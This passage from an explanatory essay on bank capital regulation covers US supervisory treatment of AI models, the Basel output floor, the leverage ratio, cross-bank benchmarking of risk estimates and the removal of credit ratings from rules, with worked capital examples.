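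Some of the other changes are defensible. Reviewing an unchanged minor model every year takes time that a bank could spend on an important one. The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, but it would still cover a value-at-risk model like JPMorgan's, whatever software it ran on, because that is a statistical method. The rules for vendor models have changed less than news reports might suggest. The 2011 guidance already covered these models, and the agencies still expect a bank to understand a vendor model's design and data and to compare its output with later outcomes.

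The guidance excludes generative AI, which writes text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves each bank's own risk management to decide how to control them. If a language model writes a memo recommending a loan, the guidance covers the conventional model that produced the default probability quoted in the memo, but not the memo itself. An opinion article in American Banker approved of removing a framework that didn't fit language models but saw a risk in not replacing it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised only that the agencies would ask banks for information about their use of AI.

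By June, US bank examiners were asking banks where they used AI in areas such as lending and how people oversaw it, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which relied on unnamed sources. On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate AI systems. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence in general.) In the framework, OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to what could go wrong and how freely a system acts than to how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts documents.

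The OCC's AI framework imposes no new requirements on banks. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, examiners may consider whether the people who oversee a high-stakes system have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. Those are better questions than whether a person is present, and they partly address Green's complaint, but they don't cover what the overseer earns if the system's answer stands. The OCC also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

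### A floor under the model's answer

The remaining measures don't depend on anyone's vigilance. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA), the total on which regulators base its capital requirement. The bank calculates this total once with its own models and once with the standard tables, and then uses

RWA = max(RWA from models, 0.725 × RWA from standard tables)

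The table below applies this to the €1 billion of home loans, with the floor at 55 per cent and at its full 72.5 per cent. It assumes that each loan is 60 to 80 per cent of the house's value, which means a risk weight of 30 per cent in the Basel standard table. The last row is for the leverage ratio, a separate rule. All figures are minimums without extra buffers.

| Rule | Required capital |
|---|---|
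| Bank's old estimate (1%) | €20 million |
| Bank's new estimate (0.5%) | €12.5 million |
| Standard table | €24 million |
| Floor at 55% of the standard table | €13.2 million |
| Floor at 72.5% of the standard table | €17.4 million |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | €30 million |

If the bank held only these loans, the new estimate would save it €2.6 million under the full floor, instead of €7.5 million. Once the floor applies, an even lower estimate would save nothing more. The floor therefore weakens the motive to understate risk and limits the damage from an honest mistake that everyone missed.

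But the floor applies to the whole bank and not to each type of loan, so a cautious estimate for one type can offset a low estimate for another. Suppose the bank also has €1 billion of company loans that require €65.6 million of capital under its own model and €80 million under the standard table. The total under its own models is now 12.5 + 65.6 = €78.1 million, which is above the floor of 0.725 × (24 + 80) = €75.4 million. The floor therefore has no effect, and the bank keeps the full €7.5 million saving on its home loans.

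The floor also has drawbacks when the model is right. If the true default probability is 0.5 per cent, the bank in the first example must hold €4.9 million more capital than its risk justifies. Once the floor applies, two borrowers in the same row of the standard table require the same capital, so the bank has an incentive to prefer the riskier one, who pays more interest. Banks had the same incentive under the 1988 rules.

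Behn and colleagues' German data are good evidence of the problem the floor is meant to solve, but there is much less evidence on how banks behave under a full floor. Australia has applied one since 2023. In the EU the floor is 55 per cent in 2026 and rises to 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary relief for some mortgages and company loans beyond that. In the table, the current 55 per cent floor adds only €0.7 million to the result of the new estimate. Britain plans to start its transition in January 2027, while Canada halted its increases at 67.5 per cent in 2025. The United States already has a stricter version under a 2010 law, which requires its largest banks to meet the minimum in full on the standard calculation as well as on their models.

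### Ignoring risk altogether

The leverage ratio does not use risk estimates. It divides a bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by its total assets and certain other commitments. The Basel minimum is 3 per cent, which for the home loans means €30 million, more than either of the bank's estimates would require. If these loans were the bank's only business, its default model would not affect the minimum capital it had to hold.

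Most banks also hold riskier assets, so their risk-based requirement is usually higher than the leverage requirement. Banks must hold Tier 1 capital equal to 8.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, including the standard buffer, so the 3 per cent leverage ratio requires more capital only when the average risk weight falls below 3 ÷ 8.5, or about 35 per cent. A bank's average can fall that low because its assets are very safe or because its models make them look very safe. A supervisor can't tell which from the leverage ratio, but the bank has to keep a minimum of capital in both cases.

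In the speech in favour of simple rules mentioned earlier, Haldane reported that leverage at the end of 2006 helped to predict which of about 100 large banks would fail in the crisis, while risk-based capital ratios did not. However, most of these banks had no leverage requirement at the time. Once regulators set a minimum for a ratio, banks have a reason to manage it, and it may predict less well. Some banks, for instance, have shrunk their balance sheets for a few days around the reporting date.

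The larger danger is that a bank bound by the leverage ratio gains nothing from holding safe assets. In an ECB working paper, *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-taking and Bank Stability* (2017), Michael Grill and colleagues found that the requirement encourages highly indebted banks to take somewhat more risk, but that the additional capital more than offsets it. The ratio works well at limiting the harm when people fail to check risk estimates. It also removes a bank's reward for underestimating risk, but gives it a reason to hold riskier assets.

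The EU has enforced the 3 per cent minimum leverage ratio since 2021. American regulators have recently relaxed their stricter version. They reduced the requirement for the main banking subsidiaries of the largest groups from 6 per cent to at most 4 per cent from April 2026, because they thought the old level discouraged banks from dealing in government bonds. The purpose is reasonable, but the change also makes regulators rely more on the risk-based rules.

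### Comparing estimates for the same borrowers

Supervisors can also ask many banks to estimate the risk of the same loans. In 2013 the Basel Committee did this with 32 large banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. In the extreme cases, the differences could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 per cent to about 8 or 12 per cent, though most banks stayed within 1 point of 10 per cent.

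One low estimate proves little. But if a bank's errors were independent across borrowers and centred on the median estimate, it would fall below the median for about half of its borrowers, and the chance of falling below for 16 or more out of 20 would be only 0.6 per cent. An overworked supervisor could spot that pattern without examining the model and use it to decide which bank to visit. The comparison also makes it riskier for a bank to understate risk when other banks do not. Behn and colleagues found that German banks underestimated risk less when a company had an outside rating, which is consistent with this, although it doesn't prove that comparison was the reason.

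Comparison fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If all the banks built their models on the same good years, the median estimate will be too low and the most careful bank will look like the outlier. It may then lower its estimates to fit in, much as the modellers of the Gaussian copula kept to the version that other banks used. Since 2013, EU law has required supervisors to compare banks' models regularly and to act where a bank underestimates its capital needs without good reason, but to do so without imposing preferred methods or causing herd behaviour. The European Banking Authority still organises these comparisons. Banks have to do a good deal of reporting for them, and they have no effect unless supervisors follow up the results, so they depend on people more than the floor or the leverage ratio does.

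### Taking ratings out of the rules

In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their regulations with other standards. Under the OCC's version, a bank may treat a bond as investment grade only if the bank itself has concluded that the issuer is likely to pay in full and on time. This does not guarantee that anyone checks, because a busy bank can still look up the rating and write an analysis to fit it.

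For securities made from pools of loans, the regulators replaced ratings with a formula. It starts from the capital the loans would need if the bank held them directly, which for ordinary American home loans is 4 per cent. It then adjusts this for the share W of loans that are in serious trouble:

K = (1 − W) × 0.04 + 0.5 × W

A bank must hold a dollar of capital for each dollar it invests in a tranche that lies wholly below K, and the requirement falls quickly for tranches above K. In the earlier example, the BBB tranche took the pool's losses between 4 and 6 per cent. If none of the loans are in serious trouble, K is 4 per cent, and the formula requires about 63 cents for each dollar of this tranche. The old rules required 8 cents because the tranche was rated BBB. If 5 per cent of the loans are in serious trouble, K rises to 6.3 per cent. The whole tranche is then below K, so the bank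 must hold the full dollar regardless of the rating.

The effect on CDOs is even greater. For an AAA tranche protected against the first 25 per cent of losses on a pool of such BBB securities, the formula requires about 92 cents of capital per dollar, while the old rules required 1.6. Under the formula, a bank would have gained nothing from a generous rating on such a security, and it would hardly have mattered whether anyone at the bank examined it. But the formula can't distinguish careful lending from careless lending until borrowers stop paying.

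These rules remain in force in late 2026, but they apply to banks. As described earlier, insurance regulators replaced ratings with estimates from firms they hired, and insurers' capital requirements fell. Private investors can use ratings however they like. Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner found that American bond funds kept writing ratings into their investment rules after the reform. A fund manager who may buy only investment-grade bonds, and whose results depend on their yield, has the same reason as before the crisis to welcome a generous rating.
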